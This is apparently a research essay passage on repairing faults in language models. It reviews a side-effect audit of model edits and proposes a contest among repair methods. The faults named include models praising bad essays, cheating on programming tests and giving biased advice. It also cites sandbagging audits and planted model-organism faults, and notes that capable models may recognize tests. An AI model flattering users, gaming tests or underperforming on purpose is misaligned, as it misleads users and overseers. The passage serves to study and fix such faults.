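Someone checking a fix for side effects can't write a test for every possible one. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They group prompts by topic and give the same prompts to the original and changed models. A language model reads about 20 answers from each and proposes a hypothesis about how they differ. A second language model is then given the hypothesis and one new answer at a time, without being told which model wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits the hypothesis's description of each model. A hypothesis passes if these scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

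To check the audit, Pope and colleagues gave a model 36 personas through its prompt. The audit identified the persona in every run, even though it used prompts about other traits. They then applied the audit to three real changes: ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B, a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the average number of hypotheses that passed over three runs, and the column headings give the number tested.

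| Change | Personal views (135) | Sentence completion (50) | Common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten factual edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model often drifted into discussing politics in Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits involved Tirana, Albania's capital, so the new facts were probably affecting its answers on other subjects. The model was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard test that checks only whether the model answers "Yes" or "No" showed almost no change in its views.

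The unlearned model left sentences unfinished and got facts about people wrong slightly more often. The model trained on reasoning stayed on topic better and rejected harmful ideas more consistently, so a large change in behavior can be an improvement.

These results do not show that edits have more side effects than fine-tuning, because the three changes had different aims and involved different models. There was also no comparison with ten random edits of the same size, which would have shown how much of the drift came from the edited facts. The audit costs about nine cents per hypothesis, so developers could run it after every repair, but its results depend on the choice of prompts and it can miss rare failures.

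### A proposed comparison

Nobody has published a contest between the two routes on a varied set of faults in language models. The design proposed below takes the side-effect audit, the placebo fine-tune and the use of later training from published work. The contest between repair teams, the scored forecasts and the suggested numbers are new.

The organizers would prepare twelve faults, such as praising bad essays, cheating on programming tests and giving biased medical advice. Testing only one fault, even with thousands of prompts, would show only which route works better for that fault. With five faults, one route would win on all five about 6% of the time even if the two were equally good. With twelve faults, one of two equally good routes would win on at least ten only about 4% of the time.

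Nine of the faults would be planted and three natural. The natural ones could come from models studied by Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 publicly available fine-tuned models and used 1,523 prompts to measure how fine-tuning had changed each one's safety. Many of these changes were probably unintended.

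Each faulty model would go to separate teams for behavioral training, interpretability-based editing and interpretability-guided training. Every team would receive the same description of the fault, 50 examples, and limits on working hours and computing. Time and computing spent building an SAE or a probe would count towards those limits. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) is a precedent for using blinded teams, time limits, harmless decoy models and a referee, although it had too few models for statistical conclusions. Assigning two teams to each route would help separate a method's quality from a team's skill. A simple system prompt would serve as a further baseline.

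To measure generalization, the organizers would use 3,000 prompts that no team had seen. One group would test for the fault in new situations, such as flattery about a business plan when the examples were all about essays. A second would check that the model still praises good work, and a third would contain cues from the data used to plant the fault.

Planted faults make locality easier to measure because the organizers still have the model from before the fault. They would run Pope and colleagues' audit on that model and on each repaired one. A perfect repair would leave no difference between the two. Running the same audit on the faulty model would show which differences came from planting the fault rather than from the repair. The organizers would also make placebo repairs by fine-tuning one copy on unrelated text and giving another a random edit of the same size as the real one.

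To test whether the repairs last, the organizers would give every repaired model the same further training on unrelated material. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that training only the edited layers can erase more edits than training all the layers, so the organizers should also do a separate run that trains only the parts each team changed. They would then train each model on examples of the fault, count how many it takes to bring the behavior back, and compare that with how many it takes to teach the behavior to the model from before the fault. If the earlier model needs 500 examples and a repaired model needs only 20, the repair probably suppressed the fault without removing it.

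Before any of these tests, each team would state what it expected to break its fix. To make the answers comparable, the organizers would also list conditions such as prompts in French, long conversations and 4-bit compression, and ask for the probability p that the fix fails under each. The score for a forecast is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the fix fails and 0 if it holds. Lower scores are better, and a team that always answered 50% would score 0.25. Outsiders who had seen only the repaired model's outputs would make the same forecasts. This would test Gao's claim that developers who understand why a fix works will have some warning before it fails. If an editing team forecast no better than the outsiders, its analysis would have added little to auditability.

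### How to read the results

The results would favor editing if edits matched training on the hidden prompts, had fewer side effects and lasted as long, and if the editing teams made better forecasts. They would favor behavioral training if it generalized better or lasted longer without more damage, or if it equaled editing on every measure, since it needs no analysis of the network. Guided training would have to beat ordinary training on similar data and, to show that the analysis had helped, a version that used random directions instead. A route might do better on knowledge but worse on dispositions, and the average over all twelve faults would then be a poor guide for a developer with one fault to fix.

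The biggest risk is that planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, which would favor editing. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found traces of the finetuning in the activations of 33 model organisms, even on unrelated text. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues planted three harmless habits in small models by seven training methods, adjusting the training so that each habit appeared about equally often. The methods still differed greatly in how easily interpretability tools could detect the habits. Habits were often harder to detect when the researchers mixed them into the model's ordinary preference training, which is closer to how natural faults arise. The organizers should therefore plant each fault in at least two ways, including this one, and check whether the same route does better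 each time.

Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that interpretability tools gave different results depending on how much of its general ability a model had kept. The paper recommends averaging the weights of the faulty model and the original. In one model with a bias about patients' ages, a mixture of 80% faulty and 20% original weights kept the bias at full strength. But even if a model otherwise seems normal, its planted fault can be shallower than a natural one.

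Model size could also change the outcome, as it did for the SAE edits in particle physics, so the organizers should repeat part of the contest on a much larger model. More capable models may also recognize that the hidden prompts are a test. If one route won on the planted faults and the other on the natural ones, the natural faults should count for more, but three of them would be too few to show which route is more reliable.
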